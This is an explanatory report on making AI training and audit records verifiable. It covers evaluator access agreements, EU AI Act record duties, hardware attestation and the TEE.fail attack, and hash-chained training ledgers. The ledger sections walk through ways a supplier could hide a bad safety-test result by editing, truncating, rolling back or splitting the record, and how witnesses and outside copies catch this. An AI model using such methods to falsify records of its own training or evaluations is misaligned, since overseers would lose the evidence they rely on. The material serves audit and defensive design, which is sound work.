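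In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them published their conditions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms for Apollo Research. The three arrangements compare as follows:

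| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk assessors | A handful of models and selected evaluations, for six weeks | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable |
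| Other limits on publication | No veto by Anthropic | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether this was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this and any redactions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

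OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but also concludes that it falls short of Altman's September pledge.

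One part of OpenAI's programme is close to an audit of a training run. Mowshowitz reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and see transcripts and monitoring records from the run. A signed record of the run could show whether the checkpoints METR receives came from that run.

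Even deep access may leave the public with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

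A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the company could not share the omitted information even with the committee, because it might help other developers speed up. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Salted commitments could help a little. An evaluator could publish a commitment to each redacted document and keep the salts. If a court or regulator later obtained the documents, the evaluator could show that they were the ones it had relied on. Until then, readers would still have to trust the evaluator about what the documents contain.

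R-17's supplier could adopt the better parts of these arrangements. Its auditor would have read-only access to every record and would sign the audit report with a key that the supplier doesn't control. The contract would list the grounds for redaction in advance and allow the auditor to state what it had requested but not received.

### Does such a record satisfy the EU AI Act?

*AIBoMGen* presents verifiable bills of materials as a way to comply with the EU AI Act. The relevant duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in the electricity supply. A chatbot that explains electricity bills probably isn't high-risk, but a system that controls the grid might be.

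These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and the later one for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as lifts. Four of the Act's articles matter most for records:

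| Article | What it requires | What R-17's certificate would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 11, with Annex IV | Technical documentation, including the origin and selection of the training data, and dated and signed test reports | Identifies the data files and settings, but doesn't explain where the data came from or why the engineers chose it |
| 12 | The ability to log events automatically over the system's lifetime, mainly to detect risks and monitor its operation | Very little, since it covers training |
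| 18 | Keeping the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market | Helps to show that the files are unchanged |
| 19 | Keeping the automatic logs for at least six months | Nothing, unless the supplier also signs those logs |

The paper's claim is therefore only partly right. The platform can reliably document a run's inputs, which covers one part of Annex IV. The designers note that a bill of materials could also have fields for consent and licences, but the platform could record only what the developer entered in them. Beshane is more cautious and does not claim legal compliance. Logs can support the human oversight that Article 14 requires, but they do not provide it.

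None of the four articles mentions digests, digital signatures on logs or storage that nobody can overwrite. Annex IV requires responsible people to sign test reports, but doesn't specify how. Article 15 comes closest, because it requires protection against outsiders who try to alter how a system behaves, including by poisoning its training data, but it doesn't cover the records about the system. As these articles are worded, a supplier could keep its documentation in ordinary files that an administrator can edit. Tamper-evidence would make those files more credible to a regulator, but the Act doesn't require it.

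The different retention periods could also cause trouble if a supplier treated a training run's event log as an ordinary log and deleted it after six months. The certificate would still contain the last chain value, but nobody could recompute it or find out what had happened during the run. The supplier should therefore keep the training log, the salts and the old public keys with the technical documentation for the full ten years. If it replaced its signing key every year, an auditor might need ten or more public keys to check all the certificates from that period.

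## Certificates signed by hardware: Atlas and the TEE.fail attack

R-17's auditor has to trust the people who run the supplier's training platform. Dividing their powers makes cheating harder, but they all work for the company under audit. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature, offers a different basis for trust. It isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, encrypts its memory and signs a report of the software loaded into it. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key, which even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to extract.

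Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main versions for servers, isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that without a signed report, the operator could secretly leave the memory unencrypted, alter the program before loading it, or run a different program that imitates the right one.

### Remote attestation step by step

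Remote attestation is the procedure by which someone elsewhere obtains and checks such a report. Suppose R-17's training code and the platform's recording program both ran inside an Intel virtual machine. The procedure would go like this, with invented digests:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial memory. The result, 3fa86b10, is the measurement.
2. The recording program hashes the dataset and other inputs as the training code reads them. After the run, it writes the certificate.
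3. The program asks for a report and supplies the certificate's digest. The report has a field that software can fill freely, which receives this digest, and a field for the measurement, which software cannot set.
4. An Intel component on the machine signs the report with an attestation key. A second key, specific to that processor, certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key.
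5. The auditor follows these certificates back to Intel's root certificate and checks that Intel has not revoked any of them.
6. The auditor compares the measurement with the expected value, and the free field with the digest of the certificate the supplier sent.

The last step needs an expected value. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that an auditor can compute this value independently if the software is public. If only the source code is available, the build must also be reproducible. If the software is secret, the auditor has to take the value from its developer and learns only that "something with this digest" is running.

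The measurement also covers only what was in memory at the start. Linux can log the digest of each file that the virtual machine opens later and add every entry to a protected register. This works like R-17's event log, except that the operating system cannot rewrite the last chain value. If the logging rules covered libraries, the log would include the digest of the altered data-loading library from the shared cache in the earlier example. The auditor would still need the official library's digest for comparison.

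### What the hardware adds to the platform's signature

With TP-3 alone, an administrator who changes the recording program can have it sign a false dataset root. A hardware report exposes the change, because the altered program has a different measurement and step 6 fails. The auditor no longer has to trust the machine's operator to run the right software. The dataset root is also more credible, because the auditor knows which program computed it and can read that program's source code.

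Like TP-3's signature, the hardware's signed report cannot reveal an edit made to the billing file before the run. If the approved training code contained a backdoor, the processor would measure the code and sign the report as usual. Imamura traces this objection to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who pointed out that a digest identifies a program but does not show that the program has any desirable property.

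Imamura proposes to narrow this gap by running the audit inside a TEE. A public auditing program examines the secret source code, and the hardware report binds the code's digest to the verdict. A second report, generated when the code is built in a TEE, links the source code to the finished program. The auditor can then learn that the running program passed certain tests without seeing its code. Imamura's prototype implements only the audit step, using a standard security scanner for Python scripts. In principle, the same method could certify a secret model's score on a safety benchmark.

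As with R-17's safety tests, a developer could show only the favourable audits, so Imamura advises customers to specify the required tests themselves. A scan that finds no known flaw in R-17's training code would also not show whether the engineers had chosen suitable data.

### Atlas: hardware reports across a model's life

R-17's certificate describes one run, but a model also passes through data preparation, evaluation and deployment, often on different companies' machines. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system designed at Intel Labs, joins hardware reports from all these stages.

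Each company that processes data or models installs a program called an attestation client. The client hashes the inputs and outputs of a processing step, which runs inside a TEE, records the software and operations involved, and signs this record with a key generated in the TEE. As in a hash chain, the record also contains the digests of the records for the step's inputs. If R-17's data preparation had such a record, R-17's own record would contain its digest, and a later record for the quantized model would contain the digest of R-17's record.

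The clients send their records to a transparency log, a ledger that outsiders can check. The log is a Merkle tree to which the operator only adds entries, and it also stores the expected digests of approved files and software. A verification service performs three checks on each input:

- The expected party signed the record, and the file has the expected digest.
- The hardware report shows that the recorded step ran on the expected system.
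- The chain of earlier records is intact, as far back as the customer's policy requires.

The prototype adds these functions to Kubeflow, a common tool for running training pipelines, and uses TDX and an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two pipelines. One fine-tuned BERT, a language model, and covered the stages from the pre-trained model to deployment. The other ran on Intel processors and fine-tuned BGE rerankers, models based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B that sort search results by relevance.

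Atlas added less than 8% to training time in all tests, mainly because writing the records took time. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. For R-17's 700-minute run, 8% would be 56 minutes, far more than AIBoMGen needed for its small models, but Atlas observes the pipeline throughout. The team calls its figures preliminary and gives no absolute training times, so 8% is a rough guide at best.

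The prototype's main gap is that it did not attest graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in training. It also did not coordinate TEEs across several machines, as a large run would require. As in AIBoMGen, the system checks its own work, because the team built the verification service into the client for convenience. The security analysis consists of arguments about how the design counters each threat, and the paper reports no attempts to attack the prototype.

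Hardware for the first gap now exists. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system whose graphics processor has its own protected mode and whose hardware encrypts the links to the main processor and between graphics processors. A verifier checks an Intel report and an NVIDIA report together. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains the NVIDIA check for the previous generation, Hopper. The verifier looks up the reported driver and firmware versions, downloads NVIDIA's expected measurements for them, and compares each one with the reported measurement. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses both kinds of report to attest properties of large generative models.

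Atlas assumes that training companies, model hubs and the producers of models and data may cheat. It trusts the log's operators, the verifiers and the hardware, and excludes physical attacks. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because the training company that might cheat usually has physical access to the machines.

### TEE.fail

The exclusion became more important on 28 October 2025, when researchers mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to servers, they observed the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost under 1,000 dollars and is within reach of hobbyists. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around 170,000 dollars.

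The attack exploits encryption designed so that the same data at the same memory address always gives the same encrypted value. An observer can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Intel's older TEE for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version gave up some protection to support up to a terabyte.

On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the processor-specific key that certifies attestation keys (the second key in step 4). They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for software that had never run in a TEE. The machines had the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to systems with all current security updates, so a verifier that required this status would have accepted the forged reports.

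For R-17, an attacker with such a key could sign a report containing the approved measurement, 3fa86b10, and the digest of any certificate. All six steps would appear to succeed, even if the training run had never happened.

On AMD hardware, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report forging AMD's attestation reports. Recovering a signing key might be enough to defeat a system like Atlas, in which a key generated inside the TEE signs the training records. An attacker with that key could sign false records while the hardware report remained genuine, though nobody has demonstrated this against Atlas.

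TEE.fail extended an earlier attack, WireTap, to newer memory. Intel (2025) describes WireTap together with Battering RAM, in which other researchers made two addresses refer to the same memory and could then read and change protected data. Intel says that a stronger "cryptographic integrity" mode, available on newer processors, gives additional protection against Battering RAM. But in a technical paper of April 2026, Intel (2026) sets out how little either mode promises against someone with physical access:

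| What the attacker tries | Software attack, either mode | Physical attack, basic mode | Physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read protected memory | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Change it | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Put back older contents | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The partial protection against reading applies only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once. TEE.fail's authors watched it change over time.

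### Borrowed reports

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation without using a protected graphics processor. They took a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer and presented it as their own. The report proved that a protected graphics processor existed, but did not tie it to the virtual machine that was supposed to be using it. With this report and a forged Intel report, the researchers could pass both checks while running programs with no TEE protection.

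A nonce alone does not prevent this. If R-17's auditor sends one, a dishonest operator can forward it to the other computer, get a report that contains it, and send that report to the auditor.

One remedy is to put the NVIDIA report inside the Intel report, so that one signature covers both. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a platform that does this using the Intel report's free field. This helps if the measured software obtains the NVIDIA report directly from the attached device. However, an attacker who has stolen Intel keys could still forge the Intel report and put a borrowed NVIDIA report inside it.

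In 2026, researchers found a related problem in some methods of attaching a hardware report to an encrypted internet connection. The attacker opens a connection to a genuine TEE, then reuses its report in a separate connection to the victim. The victim believes this connection ends inside the TEE, but the attacker can read everything sent over it. The August draft of IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) finds that a proposed replacement for one flawed protocol still does not prevent this, because it does not use the connection's shared secret to bind the report to the connection.

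Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* disputes headlines that declared confidential computing broken. Anjuna sells products in this field, but its narrower reading seems right, because the flaw is in how these protocols use the reports. The flaw would not let anyone change R-17's certificate, because the report covers that certificate's digest. But if the supplier used one of these protocols to send its billing data to a rented machine, an attacker could steal the data.

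### When "out of scope" is an adequate answer

The manufacturers do not regard the TEE.fail attack as a failure of their products. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protection does not cover such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a processor update cannot change the memory encryption, so a fix for existing machines looks unlikely in any case. Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026).

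Intel suggests that programs add fresh random values to sensitive data each time they write it, which takes extra storage. This could protect particular secrets in R-17's recording program, but the supplier cannot rewrite Intel's own signing component to do the same.

The manufacturers' answer is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Rezabek (2026) notes that such a customer trusts the cloud provider to protect the hardware, and that contracts and the threat of legal action bind the parties. The TEE then protects the customer from other tenants, compromised system software and remote administrators. If R-17's supplier rents machines from a provider with no stake in the audit, the supplier's engineers cannot reach the memory, so the auditor can give the hardware report considerable weight.

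The answer fails when the supplier owns the machines, because the auditor wants protection against the supplier, and the supplier can open its own servers in private for as long as it likes. The equipment for the attack costs very little compared with training a large model. A hardware report therefore shows little more than that the supplier either ran the approved software or was willing to tamper with its own hardware. It still helps against a single dishonest administrator who cannot enter the server room.

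In intermediate cases, a cloud provider may have invested in the developer, or a developer may rent a whole building and send in its own technicians. For this reason, Imamura recommends a neutral host with nothing to gain from forging certificates or stealing the developer's secrets. Large cloud providers are natural candidates because they control access to their data centres and often keep the locations secret. The auditor should therefore ask who has physical access to the servers as well as who owns them.

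### Tying a report to a particular machine

A standard hardware report does not identify the machine's owner. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes three things that people often confuse: protecting a computation, proving which software runs, and proving who has custody of the machine. Several schemes now try to prove custody.

In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it operates. The verifier first checks the hardware report as usual, then checks that the processor identifier in the report or the manufacturer's certificates matches one the organisation signed. If an attacker extracts the keys from a server at home and claims that the server belongs to a cloud provider, the verifier rejects even a forged report, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen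 key to a processor the provider has not certified. In the prototype, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements. Sakurai compares these and other approaches, though as the designer of one of them:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main drawback in Sakurai's account |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Only for cloud providers, and only on AMD |
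| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Only on Intel |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that runs the machine | Relies on that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security module | The module is slower and open to attacks of its own |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations | Registration needs costly checks and a majority vote |

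Proof of Cloud may be worth using for an audit despite its drawbacks. Its members can see in person where a machine is, so the evidence does not have to come from the owner. If R-17's supplier signed an endorsement for its own server, the auditor would learn only that the party under audit had access to that server.

TEE Anchor assumes that nobody has physically attacked the organisation's machines, including before delivery. If someone extracted a server's keys before a cloud provider bought it, the provider's endorsement could make forged reports more credible. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant keys when the machine goes into service.

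Endorsements can also remain valid after a machine leaves its owner's custody. The draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends short validity periods, but reports that Intel's software issues endorsements for five years by default. If a cloud provider sold a server three years into that period without withdrawing its endorsement, the buyer could attack the machine and present its reports as the provider's for another two years.

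## Ledgers of training steps and how their history can be rewritten

A training-step ledger has an entry for every step or every checkpoint. It is more detailed than a hardware report, which identifies the program that ran, or R-17's event log, which has only four entries for 1,200 training steps. An auditor can learn little from the report or the log about what happened to the model at step 450.

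### A ledger that commits to data and weights

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed such a ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, for markets in which buyers pay for data according to how much it improves a model. Before training, the trainer records C_D, the Merkle root of the list of document identifiers, and C_0, a commitment to the initial weights. With θ_t for the weights after step t and r for a random value, each commitment to the weights is

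C_t = SHA-256(JSON(θ_t, r))

After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer adds an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents used, some test results and C_t. A hash chain joins the entries:

h_0 = C_0, h_t = SHA-256(h_(t-1) || JSON(entry_t))

At the end, the trainer produces a fingerprint of the run: C_D, C_0, the final commitment C_T, the number of entries and the last chain value h_T. An auditor then makes four checks:

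1. Recompute C_D from the document identifiers.
2. Recompute the chain from C_0 and compare the result with h_T.
3. Confirm that C_0 matches the expected initial weights and C_T the delivered model.
4. Check that the reported test results and data values agree with the entries.

Xu and colleagues state that these checks do not show that the trainer ran the training correctly. A trainer could list one batch, train on another, commit to the resulting weights and still pass all four checks. Their experiments tested the pricing method on tiny classifiers and did not test the ledger.

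R-17's supplier would need to change two details. The root covers document identifiers, so someone could rewrite a document called "billing-0412" without changing the root, unless the identifier is a digest of the text. The design also duplicates the last node when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, so a list of three documents has the same root as that list with the third document entered twice. Recording the number of documents would remove this ambiguity.

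Committing to the weights after every step would also be slow, because hashing a very large model takes minutes, while one of R-17's training steps takes 35 seconds. Recording an entry every few hundred steps is more realistic.

### A ledger for reinforcement learning

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, recorded much more, but for much smaller models that learned two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed pendulum. The ledger has an entry for every transition (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) and every weight update, and the entries are chained by the same rule as R-17's event log. Each update's entry contains the checkpoint's digest before and after the update, so these entries also record the sequence of weights.

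The verifier recomputes the chain, then reruns each recorded action in the simulator with the recorded random seed and checks that the results match exactly. Across the two tasks, the ledgers held about 4.3 million records and 14,400 weight updates. All the chains were valid, and all 2.9 million re-executed transitions matched.

These checks confirm what happened in the simulator but do not repeat the weight updates. Liu therefore limits the word "certified" to the stored record and the simulator version. The checks do not establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record or that the recording program was trustworthy. Someone could run a different program in the same simulator, record it accurately and present it as the training run.

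### Why identical runs had different digests

In an early version of Liu's ledger, two runs with identical weight updates could have different digests because each update's digest also covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training. The corrected digest covers only the step number, a digest of the gradient (which determines how the weights change), and the checkpoint digests before and after the update. This let Liu confirm that adding an observer program to a run had not altered the training.

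A digest cannot reveal changes to fields it does not cover. R-17's auditor needs to know the times and machine names, but these differ even between otherwise identical runs. For each entry, the supplier could compute one digest over the fields that determine the training, for comparing runs, and another over the whole entry, for the chain.

As with certificates, an entry's digest changes if the same value is written as 0.410 instead of 0.41. Joining fields without separators can also give two different entries the same digest. For example, step 60 with batch 12 and step 601 with batch 2 both become 6012. A ledger therefore needs a canonical format, which gives each entry exactly one sequence of bytes and never gives two different entries the same sequence.

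Shaw's Oathpost does this with RFC 8785, a standard that allows only one way to write the same data in JSON, a common text format. Abdullah X gives every field a fixed width, such as eight bytes for the random seed and four for the learning rate. Xu and colleagues fix the order of the fields and round weights to eight decimal places, so smaller changes can leave their commitment unchanged.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a system that checks whether AI agents have finished their tasks, instead uses a hash that covers each line exactly as it is stored, as a DSSE signature does. This hash can detect edits, but it can't be used to compare runs whose programs wrote the same entry differently. Bhardwaj et al. also point out that private details must be removed before hashing, because removing them later breaks the chain.

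### Four attacks on R-17's ledger

Suppose R-17's platform adds an entry at the start and after every 300 steps. At each point, it also tests the model on 200 dangerous requests and records how many it answers. The ledger looks like this, with invented digests:

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Step | Model | Dangerous requests answered | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00 | 0 | 5e0b71c4 | 44 | 0d83b6f2 |
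| 2 | 10:55 | 300 | 9c41e7a8 | 20 | c5174ea9 |
| 3 | 13:50 | 600 | 2e60d5b3 | 9 | 48be902d |
| 4 | 16:45 | 900 | 71fa38c6 | 26 | e9367c15 |
| 5 | 19:40 | 1,200 | f87a20cd | 6 | 35a2f8d0 |

Someone at the supplier wants to hide the bad result at step 900. We assume for now that nobody outside the supplier has a copy of any chain value.

**Editing one entry.** The attacker changes 26 to 6 in entry 4 and nothing else. The auditor recomputes the chain, gets a different value at entry 4, and detects the edit. Published tests mostly cover this kind of attack. Liu changed one reward in a copy of a 100,000-decision record without recomputing the chain, and the verifier rejected it at the first step. Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 2,000 trials of *AuditWeave*, a record-keeping library for AI-assisted work. Verification detected the tampering every time, as the construction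 implies.

If each entry in a ledger stores only the digest of the one before it, no digest covers the last entry. Bhardwaj and colleagues call that entry the most attractive target in their ledger because it contains the final verdict. R-17's ledger stores a chain value for every entry, including the last, but an attacker can recompute that value.

**Recomputing the chain.** After editing entry 4, the attacker recomputes the last two chain values, which takes two hash computations and no secret. Checking the chain alone then won't reveal the edit. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening AI-designed genomes, offers a chain whose hashes also depend on a secret key. An intruder who can write to the ledger but lacks the key can't recompute this chain, though an administrator who has both can.

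**Cutting off the newest entries.** The attacker deletes entries 4 and 5 and passes off the step-600 model as the finished one. This is a truncation attack. The shortened chain still verifies, as it does after Shaw's database crashes. A secret key does not help, because the remaining values are genuine. The auditor needs a reliable record of how many entries there should be. R-17's settings file could supply one if it specifies 1,200 steps and the attacker cannot change it.

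**Restoring an older copy.** In a rollback, the attacker restores a backup of the ledger from 13:50, together with the step-600 checkpoint, and reruns the second half of training on different data. The platform adds new entries 4 and 5, which replace the record of the original second half. The new ledger has the expected five entries and a valid chain, so counting the entries and checking the chain would not detect the change. Only the times might look odd, if the attacker can't control the platform's clock.

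### Two histories at once

The ledger's operator can also keep both versions and show one to the auditor and the other to customers. Each reader sees a complete and valid chain, so checking either copy alone cannot reveal this split view.

Sigsum, a project that designs transparency logs, considers an attacker who controls a log and shows a false version only to isolated users. The attacker would try this only where it was likely to go unnoticed. For R-17, the target might be a single customer who has no contact with the auditor.

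### What each remedy catches

All the remedies depend on recording the ledger's state at some moment in a form that the attacker cannot replace. This is usually a signed tree head. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the root together with the number of entries. An intruder who cannot use the signing key then cannot pass off a rewritten ledger as genuine. But the operator can still sign a second history, and a tree head from an old backup still has a valid signature.

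A consistency proof connects an old head to a new one. Suppose the auditor saved the head after entry 3. Write L1 to L5 for the digests of the entries and N12 for H(L1 || L2). The two roots are then

- root_3 = H(N12 || L3)
- root_5 = H(H(N12 || H(L3 || L4)) || L5)

The supplier sends N12, L3, L4 and L5. The auditor computes both roots from these four digests and compares them with the two signed heads. If both match, the new ledger contains the first three entries unchanged. Like an inclusion proof, this proof stays short even for a very long ledger.

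The proof covers only the entries up to the auditor's last saved head. In the rollback above, entries 1 to 3 did not change, so an auditor whose last saved head dates from entry 3 would find nothing wrong, while one with the head from entry 4 would detect the attack. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety system for robots controlled by language models, likewise warns that the interval between outside copies determines how much recent history an attacker can remove unnoticed. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred of the newest events were not yet covered by a signed checkpoint, so a dishonest database administrator could have deleted them.

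It also matters who holds the copy. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a digest on an operator's screen weak evidence, an append-only build log better, and a signature from a service that the run cannot reach better still. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the organisation under audit runs the append-only log, readers still have to trust that organisation. R-17's platform should therefore send each new head to the auditor as soon as it exists. The head reveals almost nothing about the data, and sending five messages takes very little work.

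Witnesses do this comparison for everyone. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness requests a consistency proof and co-signs a new head only if it extends the last head the witness signed. One honest witness is enough to show that the log only grows. To rule out split views, readers accept a head only if N of M witnesses have co-signed it.

Any two groups of N witnesses, out of M in total, share at least 2N − M members. With five witnesses and N = 2, the groups need not overlap, so the operator could show different histories to two pairs of honest witnesses. With N = 3, at least one witness would have to sign both histories, which an honest witness refuses to do. With N = 4, at least three would have to sign both, so the log can tolerate two dishonest witnesses, but readers can't accept new heads if two witnesses are offline.

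The table compares these measures for attacks on entries that the outsider or the witnesses have already seen:

| Attack | Chain alone | Signed tree head | Head saved by an outsider | Quorum of witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one entry | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Recompute the chain | Misses it | Detects it if the attacker cannot use the key | Detects it | Detects it |
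| Cut off the newest entries | Misses it | Misses it if an older head is available | Detects it | Detects it if readers require a recent co-signature |
| Restore an older copy and continue | Misses it | Misses it if the operator signs the new entries | Detects it | Detects it |
| Split view | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if readers compare heads | Detects it |

For an external timestamp, an independent service signs a digest of the ledger together with the current time, which shows that the ledger already existed in that form. If the supplier rewrote R-17's ledger in December, it could not obtain a November timestamp for the new version. However, it could have had two versions timestamped in November and decided later which to show.

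None of these measures helps with an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers omitted or invented events in an AI agent's record 28 times. A hash chain kept by the software running the agent flagged none of these cases, and a log kept outside that software flagged all of them. For R-17, the storage system could keep its own list of the files it sent to the training machine, and the auditor could compare that list with the ledger.

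### Certificate Transparency

The web has relied on these methods for more than a decade. A browser checks that it has reached the real google.com by using a certificate from one of many authorities, any of which can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued fraudulent certificates for Google and other sites, and attackers used one to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, in which public logs record website certificates so that site owners can look for ones they did not request.

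The system has caught real mistakes. In 2015, Google used the logs to find a certificate for google.com that the authority Symantec had issued without permission during a test. But an entry can go unnoticed for a long time. From February 2024, a Croatian authority issued unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

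The logs accept wrongly issued certificates like any others, as long as they come from a recognised authority. Major browsers, including Chrome and Safari, reject certificates without evidence of logging, so an attacker usually has to leave a public trace. R-17's policy gate could apply the same rule and refuse any audit certificate that is not in an agreed log.

To avoid delaying websites, a log may issue its evidence before it adds the entry. Shaw describes this evidence as a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which has typically been 24 hours. Auditors can detect a broken promise only after that period ends, so an attacker can use a fraudulent certificate for a while before the website's owner can see it. For a model that may stay in service for months, it would be safer to wait until the entry is in the log.

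Logs themselves are vulnerable to attacks and software bugs. Sigsum cites a flaw that let outsiders run code on a Certificate Transparency log, which could have allowed them to sign false log data. In September 2025, the network operator IPng retired and replaced one of its logs after a software bug put incorrect data into the tree. An operator cannot quietly correct an entry in an append-only log, because the correction would look like an attack.

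### The state of Sigstore's log

The closest equivalent for models is Rekor, Sigstore's log, which helps only if signers check it for entries they did not make. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits improved rekor-monitor, a program that checks the log and alerts people when someone signs in their name. In the TanStack attack, such alerts could have drawn the maintainers' attention to signatures on dozens of packages they had not meant to release.

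Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that is cheaper to run. The log groups new entries and takes a few seconds to respond, but its response includes proof that the entry is in the log, so users don't have to rely on a promise of later inclusion. It no longer supplies timestamps, which must come from a separate service. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not use the new log unless such a service is available.

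Sigstore originally planned to move all users to version 2, but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", partly because the switch to post-quantum cryptography will require changes to users' software anyway. Version 2 is running, and projects can opt in.

It is unclear how far outside witnesses protect either version. Sigstore wrote that version 2 would include witnessing "soon", but its later update does not mention it. NVIDIA describes witnessing as already part of version 2. According to transparency.dev, an earlier witness network monitored Sigstore's log, and there are now 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians around the world. These devices all come from one Google team, so they are less independent than 15 separately sourced devices would be. In April 2026, Google's TrustFabric team was running test and staging witnesses but was still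 preparing one for production.

A log may also close long before an auditor needs it. Version 2 of Rekor starts a new log each year and freezes the old one, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* describes how that authority retired its older logs. R-17's supplier should follow Sigstore's advice to store the inclusion proof next to the signature. The auditor should also keep every head it receives for the full ten years, because a split view can be detected only if someone still has a head to compare.

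## Genuine certificates used again: replay, expiry and revocation

A signature check cannot detect a replay attack, because the certificate is genuine. If R-17's certificate passes in November, it will pass again in March, and it will also pass if someone presents it with a different model. An attacker can do this without a private key, using a copy of the certificate, which the supplier may well have published. To detect the attack, a verifier has to compare the certificate with something else, such as the model it came with or a list of approvals already used.

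### Four replays on R-17

By the time R-17 goes into service, it has an audit certificate, a safety result from the test team and a release approval. An attacker could misuse them in these ways:

| Replay | Fields that defeat it | What the verifier must keep |
|---|---|---|
| R-17's certificate shown with another model | Model digest | Nothing, because it hashes the model it has |
| November's safety result shown for December's weights | Model digest; for a hosted model, also a nonce | The nonce, until the answer arrives |
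| One approval used for two releases | Run identifier, purpose, recipient and a single-use approval number | The approval numbers it has accepted |
| An old version served to hide a newer one | Version counter and expiry time in a signed latest-version statement | The highest version number it has seen, and a clock |

If someone presents R-17's certificate with the demand-forecasting model, the digests will not match. The verifier must compare digests or other permanent identifiers, because a name can later belong to someone else. GitHub's *verify attestations offline* describes a command that compares a repository's name with the name in a build certificate. If the owner renames the repository and a stranger takes the old name, the command cannot distinguish the two repositories. The certificate also contains a permanent repository number, which GitHub tells users to check.

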